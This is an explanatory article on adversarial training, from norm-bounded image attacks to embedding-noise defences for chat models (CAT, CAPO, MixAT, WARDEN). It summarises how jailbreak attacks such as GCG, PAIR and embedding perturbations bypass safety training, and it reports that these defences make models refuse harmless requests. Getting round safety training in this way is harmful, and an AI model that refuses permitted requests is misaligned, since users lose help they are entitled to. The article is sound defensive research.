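# Why adversarial training against bounded perturbations is only a partial defence, and the case for perturbation-agnostic robustness

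## What does adversarial training against bounded perturbations guarantee?

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning models harder to fool. In ordinary training, a model adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until it answers well on a large set of examples. In adversarial training, an attack program first searches for the small change to each example that worsens the model's answer most, and the model then learns from the altered example. Researchers developed the method on image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories such as "horse" or "truck", and later adapted it to language models by changing the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent pieces of words. The developer has to decide in advance which changes the attack program may try. Real attackers can try others, so some researchers look for perturbation-agnostic methods, which are designed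 without assuming what kind of change the attacker will make.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has made or chosen to cause a model to err. Christian Szegedy and colleagues first observed such examples in deep neural networks in 2013. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, a set of MIT lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), describes a typical case in which a network mistakes a photograph of a pig for an airliner after an attacker adds noise too faint for a person to see. Random noise of the same strength rarely has this effect, so the attacker has to compute the right pattern. Mądry and colleagues argue that this weakness is unsurprising, because ordinary training minimises the average error on naturally occurring examples and doesn't account for an attacker.

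### Threat models and norm balls

A claim that a model is "robust" means little unless it specifies what the model is robust to. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call this specification a threat model and divide it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal may be to cause any error or a particular one. For example, a malware author wants the detector to pass a malicious file, and gains nothing if it flags a harmless one. A white-box attacker sees the whole model and its weights, while a black-box attacker can at most send inputs and see the outputs. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence and adjusts to it, because defenders cannot count on keeping their method secret. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025)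 adds computing effort to the list, and explains that white-box tests became the most common kind because they allow the strongest attacks and so measure a defence most accurately.

The bounds limit the attacker's capabilities. An attacker with no limits could paint a truck over the horse, and a classifier that then answered "truck" would be right. The defender therefore specifies a perturbation set, which contains every changed version of an input that the attacker may use. Usually these are all the versions within a fixed distance ε of the original, where ε is the attacker's budget. Researchers measure the distance with one of three norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate (for an image, any single pixel value). The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the sizes of all the changes. The versions within distance ε form a "ball" around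 the original, although the ℓ∞ ball is really a box. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the usual ℓ∞ budget is 8/255. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change every pixel value by up to eight steps.

Norm balls became popular partly because they are convenient. They are easy to search; in an ℓ∞ ball, for example, a program only has to clip any out-of-range coordinate back to the edge. They also make results comparable, since hundreds of defences can be ranked on one leaderboard if they are all tested with the same norm and the same ε. The more fundamental reason is that a small enough change to an input should not change the right answer. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) points out that digital images often discard everything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier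 should not respond differently to two images that differ by less than that.

The customary budget is eight times larger, and at that size one can test the assumption that the perturbation preserves the right answer. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) asked three people and GPT-4 to label the 2,629 attacked CIFAR-10 images, out of 10,000, that their best model got wrong. They judged 727 of them invalid because the picture no longer clearly showed the object its label named, and sometimes clearly showed a different one. Even if people label the remaining 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the attacked test set is only about 90%. All three people belonged to the research team, so the exact figure deserves some caution. The attacks also targeted an unusually robust model, and such attacks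 tend to produce changes that mislead people too. Still, one can say only that perturbations within a small ℓ∞ ball usually preserve the right answer.

### A worked example

We can compute the guarantee by hand for a very simple model, such as a linear classifier that multiplies three input values by the weights 1, −2 and 1, adds the results to get a score, and answers "yes" if the score is positive. The input (1, 0, 1) gets a score of 2.

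An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 does the most damage by moving each coordinate 0.3 against the sign of its weight, so the first goes down, the second up and the third down. This produces the input (0.7, 0.3, 0.7) and lowers the score by 0.3 × (1 + 2 + 1) = 1.2, from 2 to 0.8. No larger drop is possible, because a linear model's score changes by at most ε times the ℓ1 norm of its weights. The answer therefore stays "yes" for every input in the ball. The guarantee holds for any budget below 0.5, because the maximum drop, 4ε, is then smaller than the original score of 2.

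Shifting the input one place to the right, with the last value wrapping round to the front, gives (1, 1, 0). The score is now −1, and the answer changes to "no". If the pattern means the same thing wherever it sits, as a horse remains a horse when the photographer moves a little, the classifier has made an error. The guarantee is still true, but it doesn't cover this error. Two coordinates changed by 1, more than three times the budget, so the shifted input is outside the ball. A ball wide enough to include it needs a budget of 1, which allows the score to drop by 4, to −2, so this classifier is not robust on this input at that budget. Changing the weights would not solve the problem, because the wider ball also contains every other input made of zeros and ones, whatever its proper label. Mądry and colleagues list small rotations and translations among the natural changes that norm balls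 fail to capture.

The example also hints at why imperceptible changes can do so much harm. Their combined effect on a linear model's score grows with the number of coordinates. With three coordinates, a budget of 8/255 hardly moves the score. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so the same budget could move the score by about 96 if the model's weights had an average size of 1.

### The two loops

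Goodfellow and colleagues built their 2014 account on this arithmetic. They proposed that deep networks behave almost linearly near any given input, and derived from this a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method. It computes the gradient of the loss, which measures how quickly the model's error grows as each coordinate changes, and then moves every coordinate by ε in the direction that increases the error. For a linear classifier, the attack finds the worst perturbation within the bound. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, it made one type of network err on 89.4% of attacked images. Training such a network on a mixture of clean and attacked images cut that to 17.9%. Training with two kinds of random noise of the same size barely helped, leaving error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%, because random changes mostly cancel out. The method is still used, but *Computing Linear Restrictions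 of Neural Networks* (2019) found that adversarial images tend to lie across many separate linear pieces of the network, which contradicts the assumption that the network is linear around the input.

The standard form of adversarial training dates from 2017, when Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the whole problem as a single objective:

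Adversarial training chooses the weights θ that minimise the average worst-case loss over the examples. For an example x with correct label y, the worst-case loss is the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all perturbations δ in the set S.

Here L is the loss, which is large when the model is wrong. The attacker solves the inner maximisation and the trainer solves the outer minimisation, hence the name "min-max".

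The inner loop uses projected gradient descent (PGD) to search for a perturbation that gives a high loss. It starts from a random point in the ball, then repeatedly computes the gradient and takes a small step that raises the loss. If a step leaves the ball, the program projects the point back inside, which for ℓ∞ means clipping each coordinate. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of two pixel levels each, within a radius of eight. The best step depends on the norm. Tramèr and Boneh explain in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that the steepest ℓ2 step follows the gradient, while the steepest ℓ1 step changes only the coordinate where the gradient is largest.

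The outer loop keeps the perturbed images' original labels and updates the weights to reduce the loss on those images. The attack then runs on new examples against the updated model. Danskin's theorem would justify treating the worst perturbation as fixed during the weight update if the functions were smooth and the attack found an exact maximum. Deep networks don't meet either condition, but the loss still fell steadily in the 2017 experiments.

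Most of the computation in adversarial training happens in the inner loop. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a ten-step attack makes each training iteration take nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. A one-step attack takes far less, but Mądry and colleagues found that with larger perturbation budgets a network can overfit to it, learning to handle that one narrow kind of perturbation while showing no robustness to PGD. Researchers are still working on this failure. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (November 2026) described a fast training recipe that succeeded only half the time without a safeguard, but in four runs out of four with one. In the paper's CIFAR-10 comparison, only a multi-step method scored higher, and it took several times as much computation.

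### Certified guarantees and measured robustness

The guarantee that Mądry and colleagues give is true by definition. If a model's loss is small for the worst perturbation in S, it is small for all of them, and no permitted attack can fool the model. However, PGD finds a bad perturbation, and nobody has shown that it finds the worst. The 2017 evidence on this was indirect. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images, saw the final losses cluster tightly, and conjectured that no attack relying on gradients would do much better. They allowed that isolated, much worse points might exist. Robustness on the training images also may not carry over to new ones, and only testing or verification on new images can address that gap.

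Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) explain in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* that adversarial training minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, whereas certified training minimises an upper bound. Adversarial training gives only a lower bound because its attack may miss the worst perturbation. One common certified technique, interval bound propagation, replaces each input value with the range it could take inside the ball and pushes those ranges through the network layer by layer. This produces a box containing every output the attacker could reach, as well as some unreachable ones. If every output in the box gives the right answer, the answer is certified for every perturbation in the ball, whatever attack is used. However, the boxes grow from layer to layer, and training against such pessimistic estimates reduces accuracy.

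| CIFAR-10 network, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 (Melis and colleagues) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with PGD | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| Trained for certification | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

The attack here is AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. An attack can miss a perturbation that works, so its result is an upper bound on robustness, while a certified figure is a lower bound. The second network's true robustness is therefore between 35.84% and 36.69%. The first network scores higher under attack, but almost nothing can be proved about it, and its true robustness could lie almost anywhere from zero to 41.99%. Its near-zero certified figure rests on ten images, none of which the verification program could settle within 1,000 seconds, so it doesn't show that successful attacks exist. Exact verification is computationally hard,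 especially for networks trained with PGD. Measured robustness also has a poor record, since Carlini and colleagues observed that other researchers quickly showed most proposed defences to be flawed.

Adversarial training has held up better than most defences, and its measured scores have improved a good deal. The 2017 CIFAR-10 model kept 45.8% accuracy under its strongest attack. The best model on the RobustBench leaderboard, as recorded in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), keeps 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same budget. It still misclassifies about one test image in four, either without any attack or after a change of at most eight pixel levels. It scores 93.6% on clean images, where the best ordinary model scores 99.5%. Across all 98 models in that leaderboard category, Bunzel found that clean-image accuracy averaged 12 points below the best ordinary model and 7.6 points below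 ordinary models of the same or a similar design. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that closing the remaining gap to human performance by scaling alone would take some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips.

All of these figures, certified or measured, apply only to inputs inside the ball. The 2017 MNIST model kept 89.3% accuracy under the strongest attack at its training budget of 0.3, but its accuracy fell sharply just beyond that budget. Tramèr and Boneh note that such defences typically "offer no guarantees" against other kinds of perturbation. Carlini and colleagues call the threat model "highly limited" but defend work on norm balls, arguing that a model that fails against tiny bounded changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers. They say that success against bounded changes does not similarly imply success against realistic attackers. By their rules, fooling an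 ℓ∞-trained classifier with a change outside its stated ball does not break the defence, though it may well show that the system is of limited use in practice.

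## How are language models trained against noise in their embeddings?

An attack program can improve an adversarial image in small steps, because changing a pixel's value by one level gives another valid pixel value. It can't do this with text, because a language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and there are no tokens halfway between them. The program has to swap whole tokens, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^90 different strings of 20 tokens.

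*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) describes how much computation this takes. GCG, a well-known attack that appends a string of tokens to a harmful request, needs hundreds of thousands of model evaluations to produce one string, and adversarial training needs new attacks throughout the run. Mazeika and colleagues nonetheless trained a chat model on GCG attacks in 2024. Their algorithm, R2D2, was the first to make a large language model more robust to several kinds of attack, but it needed a lot of computation even with shortcuts.

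Perturbing embeddings avoids this problem. A language model first looks up each token's embedding, which is a list of numbers, and does all its later computation on those numbers. An attack program can therefore leave the tokens unchanged and follow the gradient to find a small perturbation to each embedding, just as it would for an image. However, the perturbed embeddings generally match no real token, so no user could type them.

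The idea is older than chat models. Around 2020, several groups added adversarial noise to the embeddings of BERT, a language model that researchers used largely for classifying text. They mostly wanted better accuracy on new text, and the noise helped by making the model's output change more smoothly. In 2023 Schwinn and colleagues turned embedding noise into an attack on the safety training of chat models. It was faster than searching over tokens and succeeded more often, which made it a natural candidate for the inner loop of adversarial training. (Latent adversarial training, a related method, perturbs the network's hidden layers instead.)

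### Continuous adversarial training, step by step

Xhonneux and colleagues call their algorithm CAT. Each example in its safety data contains a harmful request, a harmful answer that the attack is meant to produce, and a safe answer, which is always "Sorry, I can't do that."

1. The program looks up the embeddings of the harmful request.
2. It runs ten steps of projected gradient descent, as in adversarial training on images, but moves the embeddings so as to make the harmful answer more likely.
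3. It updates the model's weights so that, with the perturbed embeddings as input, the refusal becomes more likely and the harmful answer less likely. The same update trains the model to answer ordinary requests well.

Unlike most attacks on image classifiers, which aim for any error, this one aims for a particular harmful answer.

The weight update minimises the sum of three terms:

−0.5 log p(refusal | perturbed request) + 0.5 log p(harmful answer | perturbed request) − log p(good answer | ordinary request)

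The first term trains the model to refuse, and the second trains it not to comply. The second has no lower limit, because the logarithm of a probability can fall indefinitely, and in early experiments it tended to dominate training until the model refused harmless requests as well. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore added a cut-off to each of these terms, below which further decreases have almost no effect. The third term uses UltraChat, a large collection of ordinary conversations, and the training data contain seven ordinary examples for every harmful one.

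CAT limits both the radius of the perturbation and the number of steps. Each token's embedding has its own ℓ2 ball, whose radius ε depends on the average size of the model's embeddings. The setting was 0.05 for the chat models Mistral-7B and Llama2-7B and 0.075 for Zephyr-7B. The ten steps have a fixed size, so they also limit how far an embedding can move.

A second algorithm, CAPO, uses the same attack but does not need ordinary conversations in its training data. It measures how much more likely the attacked model is to give the refusal than the harmful answer, compares this with the same measure for the original model on the clean request, and trains towards a fixed gap between the two. Widening the gap beyond this target increases the loss, which reduces the risk that the model learns to refuse everything.

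### Savings in compute and transfer to text attacks

The case for training on embedding noise is that the noise takes little compute to produce and that the training also protects models against attacks made of real text. Producing one adversarial example takes 2,570 passes through the model in R2D2 and 20 in CAT or CAPO. Over a full training run, Xhonneux and colleagues count about 166 million passes for R2D2, 553,000 for CAPO and 234,000 for CAT. The 299-fold reduction they highlight compares R2D2 with CAPO; by the same count, the reduction with CAT is about 700-fold.

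The saving in actual computing time is smaller, at roughly tenfold. *MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) lists 16 hours on eight A100 chips for R2D2, at an estimated cost of $192, and 6 hours 40 minutes on two A100s for CAT, at an estimated $20.

To test transfer, Xhonneux and colleagues attacked each model with 40 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. The table gives attack success rates before and after training, and each request accounts for 2.5 percentage points. Besides GCG, the table covers AutoDAN, which evolves jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm, and PAIR, which uses another language model to rewrite the request repeatedly.

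| Model and method | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, CAT | 25% → 5% | 12.5% → 2.5% | 40% → 40% |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAPO | 25% → 0% | 12.5% → 0% | 40% → 0% |
| Gemma-2B, CAT | 70% → 5% | 12.5% → 5% | 27.5% → 15% |
| Gemma-2B, CAPO | 70% → 17.5% | 12.5% → 5% | 27.5% → 12.5% |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 87.5% → 17.5% | 65% → 0% | 90% → 77.5% |
| Llama2-7B, CAT | 42.5% → 5% | 10% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

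None of these attacks appeared in training, and none has to stay inside the balls. The robustness seems to come from the noise itself, because the same kind of fine-tuning without an attack changed GCG's success rate by at most 2.5 points. A simple adaptive attack that had worked on every request against Phi-3-Mini failed on all of them after either kind of training. In one comparison, training on noise worked better than training on text. PAIR succeeded 10% of the time against a Zephyr model trained on embedding noise, and 40% or 60% of the time (the paper gives both figures) against the R2D2 model, which was trained on text.

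Xhonneux and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, and suggest that testers could use embedding attacks in place of GCG because they take less compute. Their p-value of 0.0075 implies a sample of only four models, all variants of Gemma, so this is weak evidence. Training against embedding attacks also gave incomplete protection against other attacks. PAIR, which rewords requests, still worked on Mistral-7B 77.5% of the time, an early sign that rewording may be a problem for this kind of training. When the researchers removed the limit on the perturbation radius, embedding attacks broke every model they had trained.

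### Fu and Wang's theory

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) offers the first theoretical explanation of why training against noise that matches no real token helps defend against attacks made of real tokens. The paper studies in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights.

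The simplified prompt contains N worked examples and a query. Each example pairs a list of random numbers with an answer, which is a weighted sum of those numbers. The weights differ from task to task. The model has to predict the answer to the query. The model consists of an embedding matrix W, which transforms the inputs, and one layer of linear attention, a simplified version of the mechanism chat models use to combine information from different tokens.

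In training, the attacker may move each example's embedding by up to ε. In testing, it may instead move the original input of each of the last M examples by up to ρ. In the theory, these M examples correspond to a string of tokens at the end of a request.

The exact worst-case training loss is too hard to minimise by hand. Fu and Wang replace it with a larger expression, find the model that minimises that expression from a particular kind of starting point, and prove a bound on this model's error under the test attack:

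error ≤ C₁ × (1 + Mρ²/N²) × (σ₁⁴ + … + σ_d⁴) / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) + C₂

The σ's are the singular values of W, the factors by which it stretches or shrinks different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. C₁ and C₂ are constants that depend on the data. For a given matrix, a larger training radius ε makes the bound smaller, but the effect is slight until ε is comparable with σ_min. If W has two singular values, both equal to 1, the fraction is 2 without adversarial training, 1 at ε = 1 and about 0.12 at ε = 2. The fraction is much larger for a very uneven matrix. With singular values of 2 and 0.5, it is about 15 at ε = 1.

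The theorem shows how training in one space can protect another. Fu and Wang point out that a chat model's embedding step is also a matrix multiplication if each token is a list of zeros with a single 1. Replacing one token with another moves the list by a distance of √2, so a ball of that radius around the input would contain every possible swap at that position. However, chat models have many nonlinear layers, and producing a harmful answer isn't much like making a regression error.

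The bound also doesn't establish that the model remains useful. It is only an upper limit on the error, which need not fall as ε grows. The formula for the trained model implies that, with W fixed, its predictions shrink towards zero as ε grows. C₂ is twice the error of a model that always predicts zero, so the bound can never show that the trained model does better than that. Similarly, a low attack success rate doesn't establish that a chat model is useful, because a model that refused every request would have a rate of zero.

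The loss of usefulness can be severe. When Fu and Wang reran CAT on six chat models with a radius of 0.05 and ten steps, GCG's success rate on Mistral-7B fell from 74.6% to 7.4%. They also had a judge model compare each chat model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model. Mistral-7B's win rate fell from 91% before training to 16% afterwards, and the other five models' win rates fell by 14 to 40 points. Xhonneux and colleagues found much smaller losses on multiple-choice tests, where the score of their version of Mistral-7B fell from 54.3% to 50.7%. But they warned that such tests usually leave out the formatting of a real chat, so they can miss a model's tendency to refuse.

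The bound suggests that an embedding matrix should have neither very large nor very small singular values, so Fu and Wang added a penalty on the spread of these values to CAT's loss. On the chat model Vicuna-7B, this version won 65% of the comparisons, compared with 37% for plain CAT, and GCG attacks succeeded only slightly more often (16.4% against 12.6%). On Llama-3.1-8B, it won 30% of the comparisons, compared with 46% for plain CAT.

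These results only weakly support the theory. The new version also gave the safety terms a weight of 0.1 instead of CAT's 0.5, and that change alone could preserve usefulness. Changing the strength of the penalty fivefold made no consistent difference, which Fu and Wang attribute to how their optimiser rescales gradients.

### MixAT: adding paraphrases

CAT centres every ball on the plain wording of a harmful request. Dékány and colleagues moved some of the centres. Their method, MixAT, first rewrites the request using one of 40 persuasion strategies, chosen at random, and then searches for the worst noise around the rewritten version. The perturbation set becomes

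{x′ + δ : x′ is a paraphrase of the request, and the ℓ2 size of δ is at most ε}

On average, half of the training batches use paraphrases and half use the plain requests. The three loss terms are the same as in CAT. The noise is computed in ten steps and limited to a radius of 0.075, but the paraphrases have no such limit and can differ from the original requests as much as the 40 strategies allow.

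Different attacks succeed on different requests, so Dékány and colleagues counted a request as a failure if any of seven kinds of attempt worked, including asking directly. They measured over-refusal with XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests. These are their results for Zephyr-7B.

| Training | At least one attack works | Harmless requests answered | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98.8% | – |
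| Noise only (CAT) | 67.5% | 50.0% | $20 |
| Paraphrases only | 77.5% | 94.0% | $9 |
| Noise or paraphrases, separately | 22.5% | 47.2% | – |
| Noise around paraphrases (MixAT) | 15% | 74.0% | $11 |
| MixAT with some GCG attacks | 7.5% | 56.4% | $80 |

Training on noise and training on paraphrases protect against different attacks. GCG succeeded 55% of the time against the model trained only on paraphrases and 12.5% against CAT, which trains on noise, while PAIR succeeded 15% and 55% of the time, respectively. MixAT, which combines the two, takes less compute than CAT mainly because it trains for 300 steps instead of 760. Its attacks have to be updated as the model changes, since generating them all in advance against the untrained model raised the failure rate from 15% to 25%.

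The abstract of *MixAT* reports a failure rate below 20%, but some models in the paper did worse. The rate was 7.5% on Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model, 25% on Llama3-8B and 52.5% on Mistral-7B. The comparison with CAT is also noisier than it appears in the table. Three rounds of attacks on a single CAT model gave failure rates of 70%, 40% and 55%, while MixAT stayed between 12.5% and 17.5%. In a larger test, which used 240 requests but left out GCG, MixAT again had a much lower failure rate than CAT (6.7% against 56.2%).

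The main drawback is over-refusal. After training with MixAT, Llama3-8B answered only 40% of the harmless requests and Qwen2.5-32B answered 47%, whereas both answered 98% or more without it. Zephyr-7B answered more of them, but its rate varied from 63% to 88% across training runs with different random seeds.

### WARDEN: giving hard examples more weight

CAT, CAPO and MixAT all average the loss over the training examples, so a few requests on which the model is still weak may hardly affect the result. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) keeps these methods' attacks but changes the averaging. Its method, WARDEN, looks for the weighting of the examples that makes the total loss highest, and trains the model to reduce the loss under that weighting. A limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability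 distribution is from another, keeps the weights from becoming too unequal.

This problem has a convenient solution. Apart from a term that depends on the limit, the new loss is

T × log(average of exp(Lᵢ / T))

where Lᵢ is the loss on example i and T sets how strongly the hard examples count. Suppose a batch has two examples with losses of 1 and 3. The ordinary average is 2. With T = 10, the new loss is 2.05 and the harder example gets 55% of the weight. With T = 1, the loss is 2.43 and the harder example gets 88%. WARDEN either learns T along with the model or recomputes it at every training step.

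WARDEN puts no new limit on the embedding noise. It takes the noise radius and the number of steps from the method it builds on, and its divergence limit applies only to the weights.

Zhang and colleagues tested four kinds of attack on 40 HarmBench requests: direct requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG. WARDEN helped most where the original method had a high attack success rate. On Mistral-7B, CAPO's average rate fell from 44.1% to 20.6% when WARDEN recomputed T at every step. With a fixed T, the rate rose to 53.6% in one setting, so recomputing T matters. CAT's rate on the same model fell from 10% to under 6%. MixAT's rate on Zephyr-7B was already low, and fell from 1.25% to zero.

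Some of the gains came with more refusals. On Zephyr-7B, WARDEN cut CAPO's attack success rate from 22.6% to 12.1%, but the share of simple harmless requests that the model answered fell from 97.5% to 47.5%. On Llama3-8B, one version of WARDEN cut CAT's attack success rate from 6.25% to zero, but the model answered 65% of the harmless requests. With the other version, the model still answered all of them, but the attack success rate fell only to 4.5%.

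Zhang and colleagues say WARDEN requires a comparable amount of computation to the methods it builds on. They give no run times, but the claim is plausible because WARDEN only reweights losses that those methods already compute. They acknowledge that emphasising hard examples "does not guarantee robustness to substantially different unseen attacks". They also did not test it against PAIR and the two other automated rewording attacks against which Dékány and colleagues had found CAT weakest.

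## Does robustness to one kind of perturbation carry over to others?

Training the chat model Zephyr-7B on embedding noise protected it against different attacks than training it on paraphrases did. Image classifiers allow a more controlled test, because researchers can train copies of the same network on different kinds and then attack each copy with every kind of perturbation.

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, ran this experiment with the ResNet-50 network on photographs from 100 classes of the ImageNet dataset. Three of their five attacks add noise bounded by the ℓ∞, ℓ2 or ℓ1 norm. The fourth alters the numbers that JPEG compression stores for each patch of an image, and the fifth, an elastic attack, warps the image by shifting its pixels smoothly. They ran each attack at six or seven strengths, for 32 versions in all.

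The choice of attack strengths can distort such a comparison, since a network resists a weak attack of one kind more easily than a strong attack of another. Kang and colleagues therefore gave every attack a similar range of strengths. Training against the weakest version had to reduce ordinary accuracy very little, and the strongest version had to either reduce accuracy substantially even after training or confuse people. When they deliberately mismatched the ranges, the ℓ1 and elastic attacks looked stronger than they did in the full results.

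Training against strong elastic warps generally improved accuracy on strong warps but reduced it on all the other attacks. Training on ℓ2 noise carried over better. Compared with ℓ∞ training, it gave slightly lower accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks and higher accuracy against every other attack, at every strength where ℓ∞ training helped.

### Why a trade-off can be unavoidable

The elastic result could reflect imperfect training, but Tramèr and Boneh proved that for some tasks no classifier, however trained, can resist two kinds of perturbation at once.

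Their artificial task has two labels, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input has one strong feature, x₀, which equals y with probability p₀ and −y otherwise. It also has d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η = α/√d for some constant α.

Suppose d is 10,000 and α is 3, so η is 0.03. A single weak feature is almost useless, but the sum of the weak features has a mean of +300 or −300 and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right label about 99.9% of the time.

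An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 2η = 0.06 can shift every weak feature by 0.06 against the label. This changes their means from 0.03 to −0.03, so they look exactly like the weak features of the other class. The same budget hardly affects x₀. An ℓ1 attacker with a total budget of 2 can flip x₀ from +1 to −1, but using that budget on the weak features instead only lowers their sum from about 300 to 298.

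A classifier that relies on x₀ therefore resists the ℓ∞ attacker and fails against the ℓ1 attacker, while a classifier that relies on the sum does the reverse. Combining the features doesn't help. If the ℓ∞ attacker shifts the weak features of an input labelled +1, the result has a strong feature typical of +1 and weak features typical of −1. If the ℓ1 attacker flips x₀ in an input labelled −1, the result has the same combination of features and follows the same distribution, so any answer that is right for one attacked input is wrong for the other. The same argument works with the labels exchanged, so the error rate averaged over the two attacks is at least 1/2, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

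Tramèr and Boneh proved a similar result for ℓ∞ noise and small rotations or shifts. If the features lie on a grid, moving the image can hide the strong feature among the weak ones. If the image can be moved to N positions (49 for shifts of up to three pixels), the average error is at least 1/2 minus a term proportional to 1/√N.

These proofs show that a conflict is possible, and Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that their distributions are much simpler than real data. The conflict also depends on the attackers' budgets. An ℓ1 attacker with a budget below 1 could not change the sign of x₀, so a classifier that relied on x₀ would resist both attackers.

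### Transfer on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Tramèr and Boneh then trained networks on real images. For CIFAR-10 they used an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 and an ℓ1 budget of 2000/255, along with shifts of up to three pixels and rotations of up to 30 degrees. The table gives accuracy under attack.

| CIFAR-10 network trained on | ℓ∞ noise | ℓ1 noise | Rotations and shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.9% |
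| ℓ∞ noise | 71.0% | 16.4% | 8.9% |
| ℓ1 noise | 53.4% | 66.2% | – |
| Rotations and shifts | 0.0% | – | 82.5% |
| The worse of ℓ∞ and ℓ1 noise | 65.7% | 62.5% | – |
| The worse of ℓ∞ noise and rotations or shifts | 69.6% | – | 75.2% |

Training on ℓ1 noise gave most of the protection against ℓ∞ noise that training on ℓ∞ noise itself gives, but ℓ∞ training gave much less protection against ℓ1 noise. Almost no robustness transferred between ℓ∞ noise and rotations in either direction.

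On MNIST, robustness carried over between ℓ1 and ℓ2 noise. The ℓ2-trained network kept 68.0% accuracy under ℓ1 attack, and the ℓ1-trained network kept 50.6% under ℓ2 attack. Both networks scored close to zero against ℓ∞ noise, although ℓ1 training had helped a great deal against it on CIFAR-10. The ℓ∞-trained network kept 91.1% accuracy under ℓ∞ attack but only about 12% under the other two, barely better than an undefended network.

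Tramèr and Boneh found that the first layer of the ℓ∞-trained network had learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold. Most MNIST pixels are exactly zero, so an attacker who can raise each of them by at most 0.3 cannot reach the threshold. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker can concentrate its budget on a few pixels and push them past it. The threshold also causes gradient masking, which makes the network look more robust than it is when tested with PGD. The network's response is flat below the threshold, so PGD has no gradient to follow and fails, while attacks that don't use gradients succeed.

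Training on several perturbations at once reduces the gaps but doesn't eliminate them. On CIFAR-10, the network trained on the worse of ℓ∞ and ℓ1 noise had 61.1% accuracy when the attacker could choose either for each image. Without a trade-off, 66.2% would have been possible. On MNIST, training on all three norms gave 52.4% accuracy, compared with a possible 71.8%, and gradient masking explains part of that shortfall.

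Some of the loss comes from the training method rather than from a conflict between the two kinds of robustness. Rotating a CIFAR-10 image leaves black pixels at its edges, so a simple program could send images with black edges to the rotation-trained network and all others to the ℓ∞-trained one. Tramèr and Boneh note that this would achieve the best possible average accuracy over the two attacks, about 76.8%, while their best jointly trained network reached 73.0%.

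An attacker can also mix perturbations, for example by using part of the rotation budget and part of the noise budget on the same image. This lowered the jointly trained network's accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. Mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 noise lowered it only from 61.1% to 58.0%. The small drop fits another of their proofs, that mixing two norm-bounded attacks on a linear classifier is no stronger than using the better one alone.

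### ImageNet-UA and attacks outside the norm balls

The ImageNet-UA benchmark tests classifiers on attacks they were not trained on. Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues built it from nineteen attacks, eighteen of them new, in the 2023 revision of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019). Each attack is a function A(x, δ) that alters an image x according to a list of settings δ. In the snow attack, the settings control the brightness of individual snowflakes. PGD searches for the settings that do the most harm. A norm bound on δ limits the strength of the effect, but the altered image can still be far from the original in pixel distance.

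The main score, UA2, is a model's average accuracy over eight of the attacks at medium strength. The defender may not train on these eight but may use the other eleven to tune a method. The table gives results for ResNet-50 after ordinary training, after ℓ∞ training with a budget of 8/255, and after ℓ2 training with a budget of 5.

| Attack | What the attack adjusts | Ordinary | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
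| JPEG | Stored compression values | 0.0% | 6.9% | 39.7% |
| Elastic | A smooth warp | 4.4% | 11.8% | 11.9% |
| Wood | Rings like wood grain | 6.3% | 23.9% | 19.4% |
| Glitch | Colour shifts in horizontal bars | 0.4% | 14.4% | 12.2% |
| Kaleidoscope | Coloured polygons | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Pixel | Coarse square blocks | 0.3% | 5.2% | 9.7% |
| Snow | Brightness of snowflakes | 0.1% | 15.6% | 15.4% |
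| Gabor | Patterned noise | 0.9% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| **Average (UA2)** | | 1.6% | 10.0% | 13.9% |
| Unattacked images | | 76.1% | 54.5% | 56.1% |

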